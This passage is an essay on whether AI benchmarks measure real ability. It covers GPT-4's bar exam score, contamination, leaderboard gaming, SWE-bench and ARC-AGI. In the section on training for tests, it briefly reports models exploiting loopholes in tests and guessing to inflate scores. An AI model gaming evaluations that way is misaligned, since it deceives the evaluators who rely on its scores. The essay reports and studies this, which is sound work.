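OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test-takers. Katz, Bommarito and two colleagues at Casetext, a legal technology company, had tested an early version on the exam.

The multiple-choice questions were official ones from past exams, and each combination of prompt and settings was run three times. GPT-4 averaged 75.7%, more than seven points above the average human test-taker and 26 above ChatGPT. It did best in contracts, at 88.1%, and worst in civil procedure, at 61.1%, which is also the hardest subject for people. In torts, the law of accidents and other civil wrongs, it ranked the right answer last about 15% of the time.

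The essays and performance tasks came from the July 2022 exam. Katz and colleagues gave GPT-4 one sub-question at a time, because it wrote fuller answers that way. Two of the researchers, a law professor and a practising attorney, then compared its answers with good answers by real candidates and agreed on marks out of six. GPT-4 averaged 4.2 on both parts, and a 4 is generally a pass. It made some serious errors, such as when dividing the assets of an invalid trust, but most people who pass the bar also make errors in their essays.

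GPT-4 scored 297 points on the exam, with 157 from the multiple-choice questions, 84 from the essays and 56 from the performance tasks. With the best prompt it scored 298, the figure that OpenAI used. Either score would have been enough to pass in every state that uses the exam. ChatGPT scored 213.

### Where GPT-4 ranked among people

The claim that GPT-4 scored in the "top 10%" has less support than the score itself. Eric Martínez, then a doctoral student at MIT, tried to trace the claim's source in *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* (2024). NCBE publishes no percentiles for the whole exam, and OpenAI gave no source for its figure. Katz and colleagues had said in a footnote to their 2023 draft that GPT-4's score approached the 90th percentile on a chart available online. Martínez found that charts for the similar Illinois bar exam placed the score near the 90th percentile only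 for the February sitting. Most people who sit the exam in February failed it the previous July, and they score much lower than other candidates.

He then changed the comparison group in three steps.

1. He used the Illinois chart for July, when most people take the exam. This put GPT-4 at about the 68th percentile.
2. He removed people who were retaking the exam, since they make up about 23% of July candidates nationally and also score lower. No chart exists for first-time candidates alone, so he estimated one. Their average on the multiple-choice part is 143.8. Examiners scale the written parts to have about the same average, so the average total is 287.6. To find the standard deviation σ of the totals, he used New York's pass mark x and the share of its candidates who fail. If that share lies z standard deviations from the average μ on a bell curve, then σ = (x − μ) / z.
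3. He removed everyone who would have failed, by dropping totals below 270 and, for the separate parts, scores below 135.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th–48th | 69th | 15th |

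(For the last group, Martínez gives the 48th percentile in his summary and the 45th in his detailed results.)

The low figures for the written parts follow from a score only slightly below average. GPT-4 scored 84 + 56 = 140 points on those parts, 3.8 fewer than the average first-time candidate, which put it ahead of 42% of first-time candidates. But his figures imply that about 31% of them scored below 135. Excluding that group leaves 69 of every 100 candidates, and GPT-4 was ahead of only 11 of those, or about 16%. The 135 cutoff only roughly identifies people who passed, since a candidate with 130 on the written parts can still pass with 145 on the multiple-choice questions. Counting such people would raise GPT-4's rank a little.

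Martínez's correction is convincing. OpenAI's claim was true only of a group in which most people had already failed once. His comparison with people who passed needs more care, because candidates gain nothing from points above the pass mark, and so their scores don't show how well they could have done. Martínez made this point himself at a New York bar association event. *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive* (Alexander, 2024) reports that he compared the exam to a fitness test, in which someone who needs to run a mile in seven minutes may not train to run it any faster.

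Martínez also checked the score by repeating the multiple-choice part 50 times. GPT-4 averaged 75.6%, almost exactly the original result. A bare prompt reduced this to 70.9%, and adding worked examples raised it to 79.5%. Even 70.9% converts to about 150 points, more than the average test-taker gets, so the strong multiple-choice result doesn't depend on a well-chosen prompt.

### How far to trust the essay marks

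Martínez couldn't confirm the essay marks in the same way. Official graders are trained, receive detailed notes on what each answer should contain, and first mark 30 practice essays blind until they agree with one another. Katz and colleagues did none of this. They used good answers released by the Maryland bar as their standard, but the marks those answers had received are unknown. They did have other lawyers mark samples, and those marks were at least as high as their own.

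These precautions matter because lawyers differ widely when they mark essays. Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, a review of research on grading legal answers, describes a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors marked the same essays without a guide. The reliability of one professor's marks was 0.58, on a scale where 1 means perfect consistency, while the average of all 17 reached 0.96. Graders also tend to give more marks for length and legal jargon, both of which a language model can supply easily. (Katz and colleagues weren't simply rewarding length, since ChatGPT's answer to one evidence question was slightly longer than GPT-4's and they judged it worse.)

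GPT-4's score of 298 would fall to 270, the pass mark in most states, only if the grader had overmarked the written parts by 28 of the 140 points it received, or about 0.8 of a mark out of six on every answer. Martínez agrees that only a wildly inaccurate grader would make such an error. GPT-4's rank is much less secure. If its true score on the written parts were nine points lower, or about a quarter of a mark per answer, it would drop from the 42nd percentile to the 24th among first-time candidates, and below the 5th among those who passed.

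OpenAI's results on other exams give some reason to suspect that the essay marks were generous. GPT-4 reached only about the 54th percentile on the writing section of the GRE, a graduate admissions exam, and between the 8th and 22nd percentiles on a school exam in English literature. It did no better than GPT-3.5 on either. However, those exams test different kinds of writing, and knowing the law doesn't help with them.

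### Narayanan and Kapoor's objections

Narayanan, who later disputed Moravec's paradox, and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor criticised the use of such exams within days of GPT-4's release, raising two objections in AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*.

Narayanan and Kapoor first suspected that GPT-4's training data contained test questions. Their best evidence was that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy programming contest problems from before 2021 but none of ten recent ones. OpenAI had looked for contamination by taking three random 50-character strings from each test question and searching the training data for them. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that this would miss a question if someone had changed its names and numbers.

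This objection is strong for programming but weaker for the bar exam, as they partly acknowledged by noting that OpenAI had used public questions for most of its exams but apparently not for this one. The essays and performance tasks date from July 2022, ten months after GPT-4's training data ended, so the model is unlikely to have seen them. The multiple-choice questions are older, and copies may have circulated even though NCBE sells them rather than posting them for free. OpenAI told Katz and colleagues that none of the questions were in the training data, but it had relied on the same kind of check.

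Narayanan and Kapoor's second objection would apply even to new questions. They argued that a model has read so many similar ones that it can answer them with much shallower reasoning than a person needs. They also thought that the bar exam gives too much weight to knowledge of the law, which language models are good at, and too little to practical skills. In the terms of the first section, this is a failure of measurement invariance. Martínez makes the related point that people sit the exam without books, while GPT-4 was trained on a large library of text. Andreas Oranje (2023), who runs NCBE's assessment programmes, wrote that he was "surprised and disappointed" that GPT-4 didn't get a perfect score, since a system with access to so much expertise should be able to work out the answers.

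Katz and colleagues' results partly answer the objection that GPT-4 was only repeating what it had read. Recall is of little use in the performance test, which is set in an invented state with its own statutes and cases and instructs candidates not to assume that a familiar-looking case is the one they know. Katz and colleagues expected GPT-4 to struggle with this test because it had to set aside the real law. It mostly managed to, and did as well as it did on the essays.

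Another reply is that people also prepare by working through hundreds of old questions, and that the exam predicts little about licensed lawyers either. This is a fair criticism of the exam, but it doesn't support inferring a machine's competence from a pass, because it makes a pass weaker evidence of competence for both people and machines.

The objection is also testable. If GPT-4 passed the bar exam by reasoning shallowly, it should do much worse on legal questions that require the same knowledge but provide less help.

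### What GPT-4 had to be told

In August 2024, Benjamin Barros, the dean of Stetson University's law school, and two colleagues gave GPT-4 exam questions from a first-year course on property law (*Rethinking Generative AI's Performance on the Bar Exam*, Barros, Moore and Barros-King, 2025). These exams test issue spotting, the ability to see which legal problem a set of facts raises.

In one question, Anna agrees to sell her house to Juliet, but the house burns before the sale is complete. Does Juliet still have to buy it? Under an old doctrine called equitable conversion, the buyer bears the risk once the contract is signed, unless the contract or a state law provides otherwise. Barros and colleagues asked about this in three ways:

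- When they asked GPT-4 only to discuss the legal issues, it produced a list of things that might come up in such a dispute, including insurance and the seller's duty to disclose damage. It missed the doctrine.
- When they asked who bears the risk of loss, it mentioned equitable conversion as one of several considerations but didn't apply it.
- When they asked how equitable conversion applies, it gave a good answer.

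GPT-4 evidently had the knowledge but couldn't tell when to use it. It also missed the main issue in two other questions. When told the issue, it gave better answers but still didn't always reach the right conclusion. On 98 multiple-choice questions from the same course it scored 55%, which would have been an extremely low mark for a student, even though it had scored 79.7% on property law in the bar exam.

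Barros and colleagues attribute the difference to the help that bar questions contain. Each multiple-choice answer comes with a reason, such as "No, because the defendant waived the challenge to personal jurisdiction", so the candidate can see which rules might apply. The evidence essay that GPT-4 answered listed three objections by the defence and asked how the court should rule on each, so candidates did not have to find the issues themselves.

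The study has only three essay questions, and its multiple-choice questions may have been harder than the bar exam's. But the three versions of the house question use the same facts, so their difficulty can't explain why GPT-4 improved. Barros also knows the exam firsthand because he sits on the committee that drafts its performance tasks.

These results support Narayanan and Kapoor's view of GPT-4. Law graduates who pass the bar have almost always passed years of exams that require issue spotting, so we can expect them to have this skill even though the bar exam barely tests it. GPT-4 passed even though it could not reliably spot issues. For GPT-4, the exam proved easier than expected in the second sense, because it required less ability than people had thought.

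That conclusion doesn't hold for later models. When Barros and colleagues gave the original questions to GPT-5 in August 2025, it found the issue in all three without help, and it got 94% on the multiple-choice questions. Its answers were still inconsistent. When it was asked a second time about neighbours who had agreed not to put up satellite dishes, it overlooked the fact that one of them still owned a house there and concluded that she couldn't sue.

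### The same dispute as a question and as a client's problem

Issue spotting is only part of what the exam does for the candidate. Here is an invented question in the style of the multiple-choice part:

> A homeowner and a roofer signed a contract for a new roof at a price of $18,000, payable on completion. The contract specified Northgate shingles. The roofer finished on time but, by an honest mistake, used another brand of the same quality and price. The homeowner refuses to pay anything. If the roofer sues for breach of contract, is the roofer likely to recover?
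>
> (A) No, because the roofer did not use the shingles the contract specified.
>
> (B) No, because the roofer made the mistake and must bear its cost.
>
> (C) Yes, because the roofer substantially performed the contract.
>
> (D) Yes, because the homeowner did not object while the work was going on.

The answer is C. Under general American contract law, a builder who has done nearly everything the contract required can claim the price, less any loss caused by the defect. The examiner has made every detail useful. "An honest mistake" rules out deliberate cheating, and "the same quality and price" means there is almost no loss to deduct.

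Now suppose the homeowner calls a lawyer. She says the roofer ripped her off and there is a stain on the bedroom ceiling. The roofer has sent her a letter she doesn't understand, and she wants to know whether she can ignore it. She has a photograph of the estimate and some text messages, and doesn't mention the shingles until the lawyer asks what the estimate promised.

| | Exam question | Client |
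|---|---|---|
| Who selects the facts? | The examiner, who includes only what the answer needs and a few distractions | The client, who leaves out what seems unimportant or embarrassing, and then the lawyer, by asking |
| Who identifies the jurisdiction? | Nobody, because general principles apply | The lawyer, who must find the current law of the right state and check whether the contract sends disputes elsewhere |
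| Who notices what is missing? | Nobody, because nothing is | The lawyer, if anyone does |
| Who bears an error? | The candidate, who loses one of 200 questions | The client, who may lose money or the house sale, and the lawyer, whom the client may sue |

The missing facts can reverse the answer. In some states, including California, a roofer without the required licence can't sue for payment, even if the work is good. The exam question doesn't mention a licence, so a candidate who worried about it would be wasting time. A lawyer who didn't check might advise the client to pay $18,000 that she doesn't owe. The letter could matter even more if it is notice of a lien, a claim against the house, and she is about to sell. The urgent problem would then be to clear the title before the buyer withdraws. The client didn't ask about the licence or a lien. She may also care more about getting the ceiling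 fixed than about winning.

A model could know every rule that applies here and still give bad advice because it answered the question as the client put it. We can't tell from a bar score whether the model would ask about the licence, since the exam never requires the candidate to ask anything. To find out, we would need a test that leaves out some of the necessary facts.

### The performance test

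The performance test is the part of the bar exam most like a lawyer's daily work. Candidates have 90 minutes to write a document a junior lawyer might write, such as a memo to a supervisor. They get a file of facts, many of them irrelevant, and a library of statutes and cases. In one task from July 2022, a man wanted to annul his marriage after moving to another state, and candidates had to work out which state's law applied and whether the court could also divide the couple's property.

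Candidates must judge what to use from the file, but both the file and the library are fixed, and NCBE tells candidates that the library contains enough law to complete the task. Somebody has already interviewed the client, collected the documents, researched the law and decided what the memo should be about. Barros and colleagues call this in some ways a good example of a task that suits a language model, because an expert has written clear instructions and gathered the sources. Katz and colleagues made the task easier still by moving the instructions to the end and splitting the memo into separate questions, so GPT-4 did not have to plan the whole document.

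The examiners have good reasons for using a closed file. If candidates had to find their own facts, each would end up with a different case, and graders who already disagree about the same essay would have no common basis for comparison. The closed file also resembles some real work, since senior lawyers often give juniors a narrow question and a folder of documents. A model that does well on the performance test may be useful to a lawyer who prepares its tasks in the same way, but the result doesn't show that the model could replace that lawyer.

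### Later models and the NextGen exam

Researchers have published surprisingly few full bar exam results for later models. *Putting GPT-4o to the Sword* (2024) reports that GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, got 75.0% on sample multiple-choice questions, against 75.7% for GPT-4. Its figures for the older models match those of Katz and colleagues, so GPT-4o and the older models may have answered different questions. On Barros's 98 property questions, GPT-4o scored 63%, with eight more right answers than GPT-4, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-5 scored 94%, an improvement too large to be due to chance. Models have improved much further since then, and there is no reason to think today's best would have trouble with the old exam.

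NCBE held the first sitting of the bar exam's replacement, the NextGen exam, in the last week of July 2026. It had been developing the new exam for eight years, so the project didn't begin as a response to GPT-4. According to NCBE's *Ten Jurisdictions Complete the Inaugural Administration of the NextGen Uniform Bar Examination* (2026), 2,640 people completed the exam, and 647 in Washington State couldn't take it because of a fault at the venue. By July 2028, 52 jurisdictions will have started using it.

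The new exam lasts nine hours instead of twelve, and multiple-choice questions make up less than half of it. It tests seven skills, including issue spotting, legal research, client counselling and negotiation, so it covers the main skill that Barros and colleagues found missing from the old one. Two graders mark each written answer independently against a detailed rubric, which addresses some of the doubts about essay marks. The Bar Examiner reports that graders agreed well in trials and that scores were stable from one trial to the next. It is not yet known whether the scores predict how well people practise law, since the first candidates took the exam only a few months ago.

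Nobody seems to have published a language model's score on the NextGen bar exam yet. A good score would be better evidence of legal skill than GPT-4's pass was, particularly if the issue-spotting questions didn't name the issue. But a written question about counselling still has to describe the client, and its writer chooses which facts to include.

Nevada has chosen a different solution, a new licensing exam that its Supreme Court approved in May 2025 after the study of its lawyers helped build the case for reform (UC Law SF, 2025). In *Nevada's New Bar Exam Trades Rote Memorization for Real-World Lawyering*, Weatherford (2025) explains that one of the exam's three parts will require future lawyers to work directly with clients under supervision. They will have to find out the facts themselves from clients who may not know which ones matter.

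## 2019–2026: Benchmarks become targets for developers

Bar examiners set new essay questions for each sitting, and candidates don't see them in advance. Most AI benchmarks, by contrast, are public and stay the same for years. Developers can therefore raise a score without improving the ability the benchmark is meant to measure, and they have a reason to do so because they quote the results when they release a model.

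Chollet concluded in 2019 that skill at a task known in advance doesn't show intelligence, because developers can "buy" it with built-in knowledge or training data. He pointed to Kaggle competitions, where winning programs are often too specialised to use on the real problem behind the contest.

He therefore defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill. An intelligent system needs little built-in knowledge and little practice to become good at tasks that nobody prepared it for. If two systems start with the same knowledge and practise the same new games for ten hours, the one that plays better afterwards is more intelligent.

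The definition also takes into account how far a test departs from the practice material. Let P be the shortest computer program that does perfectly in practice, and S the shortest that does well enough in the test. Chollet defines the generalisation difficulty of the task as

H(S | P) / H(S),

where H(S) is the length of S and H(S | P) is the length of the shortest program that turns P into S. Suppose S is 1,000 bits long. If P already passes the test, the difficulty is zero. If it takes 300 bits to turn P into S, the difficulty is 0.3. There is no general method for calculating these lengths, so the formula is more useful for thinking about tests than for scoring them.

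### Goodhart's law

Chollet's argument explains how a score can rise without intelligence. Goodhart's law makes the broader claim that a measure tends to lose its link with its target once people optimise for the measure. The economist Charles Goodhart stated a version of it in a 1975 paper on monetary policy. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four forms of the law in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, and benchmarks provide examples of all four.

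- **Regressional.** The measure equals the goal plus random error, so anyone who picks the highest score also tends to pick a lucky error. A developer who tests many versions of a model and releases the top scorer will probably find that it does less well when tested again.
- **Extremal.** The measure follows the goal over the usual range but not at the extremes. While AI systems can fix only a fifth of the bugs in a software benchmark, a higher score probably means better programming. Once they fix nearly all of those with fair tests, a further gain may mean something else.
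- **Causal.** Someone raises the measure in a way that doesn't affect the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher who changes students' marks. Training a model on the test answers has a similar effect.
- **Adversarial.** Someone whose aims differ from the tester's exploits the measure. The organisers of a leaderboard want an accurate ranking, but each company on it wants to come first.

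No measure is exact, so the regressional form of Goodhart's law is unavoidable. How much harm it does depends on how the errors are distributed, according to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024). If the errors follow a bell curve, a higher score still indicates a better candidate on average, though the advantage is smaller than the scores suggest. If huge errors are common enough, the highest scorers can be worse than those just below them. This second case may sometimes apply to benchmarks, because a weak model that has seen all the answers can outscore a strong one that hasn't.

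### Choosing the best of 27 versions

On the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a request, two anonymous models respond, and the visitor votes for the better response. The organisers turn the votes into scores much like chess ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the organisers had let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before releasing Llama 4.

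Even if all 27 versions had been equally good, their scores would have varied, because each version gets a limited number of votes. Singh and colleagues report margins of error of about 21 points either way for one small model. If these are the usual 95% margins, the standard error is about 11 points. The highest of 27 random draws from a bell curve is on average 2.0 standard errors above the mean, so the published version would gain an average of 22 points from luck alone.

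| Equally good versions tested | Expected lead of the best, in standard errors | Expected lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 28 |

A real lead of 22 points on the Elo scale would mean winning about 53% of the time, which visitors would hardly notice. Such a lead matters more for a model's rank, because many models have similar scores. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model without telling the organisers. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

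In practice, a company's versions differ, so choosing the highest scorer also selects for responses that visitors like more. Two versions of a larger model, both strong in the company's internal tests, scored 1059 and 1097. Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain from private testing, but their figures are hard to reconcile. In one place they report a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, and in another about 50 points from testing 20.

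Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and had questioned its treatment there, so they had an interest in the result. But the test with identical copies is straightforward, and the argument about luck doesn't depend on who makes it. The researchers recommend that the organisers publish every score, including those of private versions.

### New copies of school mathematics problems

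Contamination is harder to measure, since outsiders seldom know exactly what a company trained its model on. One solution is to write a new test that closely resembles the old one. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models, and kept them private.

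A lower score on GSM1k would be evidence of contamination only if its new problems were no harder than the old ones in GSM8K, so Zhang and colleagues checked this. People asked to pick out the one new problem in a group of five succeeded 21.83% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones. Two language models released before GSM8K also did about equally well on both sets.

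Some newer models did up to 8% worse on the new problems. The drop appeared in nearly every version of Microsoft's Phi and in most of Mistral's models, but the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google showed little or none. Models that were more likely to reproduce the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops (rank correlation 0.6), so memorization probably explains part of the drop, but not all of it.

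Even the models with large drops could solve new problems. Phi-2 lost 6% but still got more than half of GSM1k right. Mistral's strongest model, Mistral Large, was the company's only one with no sign of a drop. Zhang and colleagues thought it unlikely that Mistral had kept the test out of the training data for that model alone. They suggested that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems even if it has seen the answers. If so, contamination is a reason to doubt a score but doesn't show that the model lacks the ability.

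### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified tests whether an AI system can repair real software. Its 500 tasks come from problems that programmers have already fixed in 12 open-source projects. The system gets a description of the problem and the unrepaired code, and its solution has to pass tests that the system can't see. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 by having software engineers check 1,699 tasks from an older version and remove those that seemed unfair.

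By February 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, and OpenAI had stopped reporting its own results. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons.

Many tests were still unfair. Engineers examined 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one task, the hidden tests require a function called "get_annotation", which the task description doesn't mention. A programmer who fixes the problem but chooses another name will fail. The faulty tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, so an honest programmer, human or machine, would struggle to score much above 84%.

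The other reason is contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of these, the hidden tests required a setting with a specific name, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the name from a later release of the software. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions from memory. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's ID.

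These examples show that the models had seen some of the answers, but not how much this had raised their scores. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, estimated the effect by disguising the software. They changed names throughout ("QuerySet" might become "LedgerSuite"), reworded the descriptions, reordered the code and rewrote parts of it without changing what it did. Four models' success rates then fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points.

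To check whether the disguise had simply made the code harder to work with, Chen and colleagues applied it to tasks that were newer than the models. Success rates held steady, so the models' familiarity with the original software seems to have helped them. Some of that familiarity is useful in real work, since a programmer who knows a popular project well can also repair it faster. We therefore shouldn't attribute the whole drop to memorised answers.

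*BenchChecker* (2026) reports that leaving out the tasks identified as contaminated lowers the ten best results by at most 11.8% overall, but by more than 20% on tasks that would take a person one to four hours. Both studies suggest that memory accounts for less than half of the score. It seems to matter most on the hardest tasks, which testers rely on to tell the best models apart.

Some developers now try to correct for memorisation. *SWE Atlas* (2026) notes that Anthropic looks for signs of it in its results and excludes the suspect tasks. *SWE Atlas*, itself a coding benchmark, also reports that models' successful solutions shared little text with the original programmers' solutions. This is good evidence against copying, but a model could still remember where the fault was. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a finding that models could recall file locations up to 76% of the time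 for SWE-bench, compared with up to 53% for files outside it.

OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but the best score on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. After a further audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. If that estimate is right, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some had tests so lenient that an incomplete repair could pass. On others, the model may have guessed or remembered what the tests required, and we can't tell which from the score.

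### Training on tasks like the test

A developer can also raise a score without using any of the test questions. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, argue that any task specified precisely enough to be a benchmark is also specified precisely enough to optimise for. Developers now train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and the training strengthens whatever led to a good score. This works best when the instructions are clear and a computer can do the scoring, and the same features make a good benchmark. Some software platforms are now used for both training and benchmarking.

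Keeping a benchmark's questions secret doesn't stop developers from training for it, because they only need to know what kind of questions to expect. AlphaZero could master chess through practice alone because every game has the same rules. But a software benchmark is supposed to measure skill at other programming work too, including work with vague instructions and no hidden tests to confirm that it is finished.

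Practising for a test can make a model worse at the real task. Kapoor and colleagues mention models that always guess on multiple-choice medical questions. Guessing raises their scores, but a doctor needs to know when the model is unsure. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that models also increasingly exploit loopholes in the tests.

Singh and colleagues directly tested the effect of training on similar tasks. They trained three copies of a small model that differed only in the share of training examples from Chatbot Arena. They then compared the copies with one of Meta's models on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from Arena visitors, and also tested the copies on MMLU.

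| Share of training examples from Chatbot Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the MMLU score fell slightly. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that the gains don't extend far beyond the Arena. They are probably right that the gains are narrow, but MMLU is a weak check, because practice at answering visitors' requests is unlikely to help much with academic multiple-choice questions. The model may have become more useful to people who make similar requests. Another language model judged the ArenaHard responses, so we don't know how much of the improvement people would have noticed.

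Benchmarks can also underestimate ability. Kapoor and colleagues point out that an agent, an AI system that works through many steps with tools such as a browser, may fail a task because a website requires users to prove they are human. That failure is weak evidence about whether the agent could have done the rest of the task.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Some testers have responded by making the questions much harder. The non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025. It has about 2,500 questions by specialists in many subjects, with short answers that a computer can mark. None of the first models tested reached 10%. In February 2026, Google reported that Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 48.4% without web search or other tools.

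The organisers had accepted only questions that leading models got wrong, so the first scores were bound to be low. A model can fail a question because it is hard or because the official answer is wrong, so this filter also favoured questions with wrong answers, an effect known as the regressional form of Goodhart's law. The research organisation FutureHouse estimated in 2025 that published research contradicted about 29% of the official answers in chemistry and biology. Specialists disagree about some of these, but a model that knew the research perfectly could still lose marks.

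### ARC-AGI

Chollet tried to make questions unfamiliar instead of difficult. His Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI, consists of puzzles with small grids of coloured squares. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after some change, and the candidate must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules vary from puzzle to puzzle but use only basic ideas such as counting and symmetry, so knowing a lot of law or history doesn't help. Most people find the puzzles fairly easy.

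The first version of ARC remained difficult for AI systems for five years. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private puzzles, and in December 2024 a version of OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on a similar set. OpenAI had included some of the public practice puzzles in its training, and the model used about 172 times as much computing as it had needed to score 75.7%. The amount of computing matters because Chollet's definition of intelligence is based on efficiency. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) finds that systems with similar accuracy can differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand.

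A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025. The best entry in that year's competition, which limited computing power, solved 24% of the private puzzles (*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, 2026). By February 2026, Google was reporting 84.6% for Gemini 3 Deep Think, which had no such limit. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* also raises the objection that the benchmark may measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle instead of general intelligence. The objection gets stronger as developers train on more puzzles of that kind.

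The third version replaces the puzzles with small interactive environments that come without instructions, so a system has to work out the goal itself. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) measures how many actions a system takes to solve an environment it has never seen. A system beats the benchmark if it takes no more actions than people do, on average across all the private environments. Leading models scored below 1% when the benchmark came out in March 2026, but scores on the first two versions also started low.

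Counting actions prevents a system from succeeding by trying everything, as a chess program can. But it covers only part of Chollet's definition, because the count starts when the system first enters the environment. A developer could build thousands of similar environments and train a model on them beforehand. The model would then solve the private environments in few actions, and the score wouldn't include the earlier training.

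### How often benchmarks stop being useful

A benchmark has reached saturation when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for this in 60 language-model benchmarks and found it in nearly half, with older benchmarks more often affected. They compared the best score on each benchmark, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅, using the index

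exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE.

SE is the uncertainty in the difference between the two scores. The index is close to 1 when the difference is small relative to SE, and close to 0 when the difference is relatively large.

The uncertainty depends on the number of questions, but Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of that number instead so that a few very large benchmarks wouldn't dominate the results. For example, suppose a benchmark has 10,000 questions and the two scores are 92% and 90%. Counting it as 100 questions gives an uncertainty of about 4 percentage points and an index of 0.78, which the researchers class as high saturation. With all 10,000 questions, the uncertainty is 0.4 points and the index is practically zero.

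When Akhtar and colleagues repeated their analysis with the full number of questions, the order of the benchmarks stayed much the same, but only 18.3% of the benchmarks remained in the same saturation category. Their finding that some benchmarks are more saturated than others is therefore more reliable than their estimate that nearly half are saturated.

They also found that keeping test questions private did little to delay saturation, possibly because developers can train on similar questions. Only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, though, so the evidence is thin. Benchmarks curated by experts resisted saturation better, but they may also have been newer, and the researchers warn that age complicates such comparisons.

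Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation of a valid benchmark can simply mean that systems have mastered the task. Scores can also cluster because the best models are all stuck at a low level, which the researchers call stagnation. A better kind of model can make such a benchmark useful again.

### When optimising for a test produces real ability

People who prepare for an exam by working through old papers often learn the subject, and a model can too. A developer who wants a higher score on school mathematics may train the model on a wide range of problems and so make it better at mathematics. Goodhart's law is a tendency, so we can't tell whether a model's ability improved just from knowing that its developer aimed at a score.

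A tester can check how much of a gain is real by measuring how much carries over to material the developer couldn't have used. Suppose a new training method raises a model's score on an old benchmark from 60% to 80%. If its score on equally difficult new questions rises from 60% to 78%, nearly all of the gain is real. If it rises only to 62%, the model has mostly learned the old questions. The tester needs scores from before and after the training, because a model that does well on new questions afterward may have done equally well before.

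The new questions must also differ enough from the old ones to test the developer's claim. Zhang and colleagues deliberately wrote problems that closely resemble the old ones, so a good score can show that a model has learned school arithmetic, but not that it reasons better about anything else. Testing that would require a task the developer had not prepared for. Such tasks are becoming harder to find, since developers can train models on almost anything that a computer can score.

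## 2025–2026: Researchers check whether benchmarks measure what they name

Even a benchmark that nobody has trained for may not measure the broad ability in its name. Raji and colleagues argued in 2021 that no fixed set of questions could represent something as broad as language understanding. They compared such benchmarks to a museum in a *Sesame Street* picture book that supposedly holds everything in the whole wide world, but has a door labelled "Everything Else" that leads outside.

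A finite test can still be informative, just as a pollster can learn about millions of voters from a random sample of a thousand. The stronger part of the argument is that benchmark creators don't choose tasks at random. For GLUE, a popular set of English-language tasks, they asked colleagues for ideas, received 30, and dropped most of them for reasons such as licensing problems and awkward formats. They couldn't have drawn a random sample, because nobody has a list of everything that language understanding involves. Yet in January 2021 Microsoft called its model's better-than-human score on GLUE's successor a milestone toward general AI.

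Raji and colleagues wanted researchers to use benchmarks only for specific tasks and study broader abilities in other ways, such as by analysing errors. Jacobs and Wallach had suggested the less drastic approach of treating the link between a score and its target as an assumption and testing it. One test is whether repeated measurements agree. They cite a rating system based on students' test results that gave an experienced New York teacher 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Few teachers improve that much in a year, so the system was probably measuring something besides teaching quality.

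Researchers can also check whether different measures of the same thing agree. Agreement can give a "false sense of security" if the measures share a fault. For example, two programs that predict whether defendants will reoffend may agree closely because both count arrests, and so miss crimes that led to no arrest.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues studied how often benchmark creators make such checks. They began with 46,114 conference papers and kept the 2,189 that mentioned both benchmarks and language models in the title or abstract. A language model screened out papers that didn't fit, leaving 522. Then 29 experts narrowed these to 445 and answered the same questions about each.

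| What the creators did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined the target ability | 78.2% |
| Gave a definition that is widely accepted | about 41% |
| Offered evidence that the benchmark measures its target | 53.4% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |

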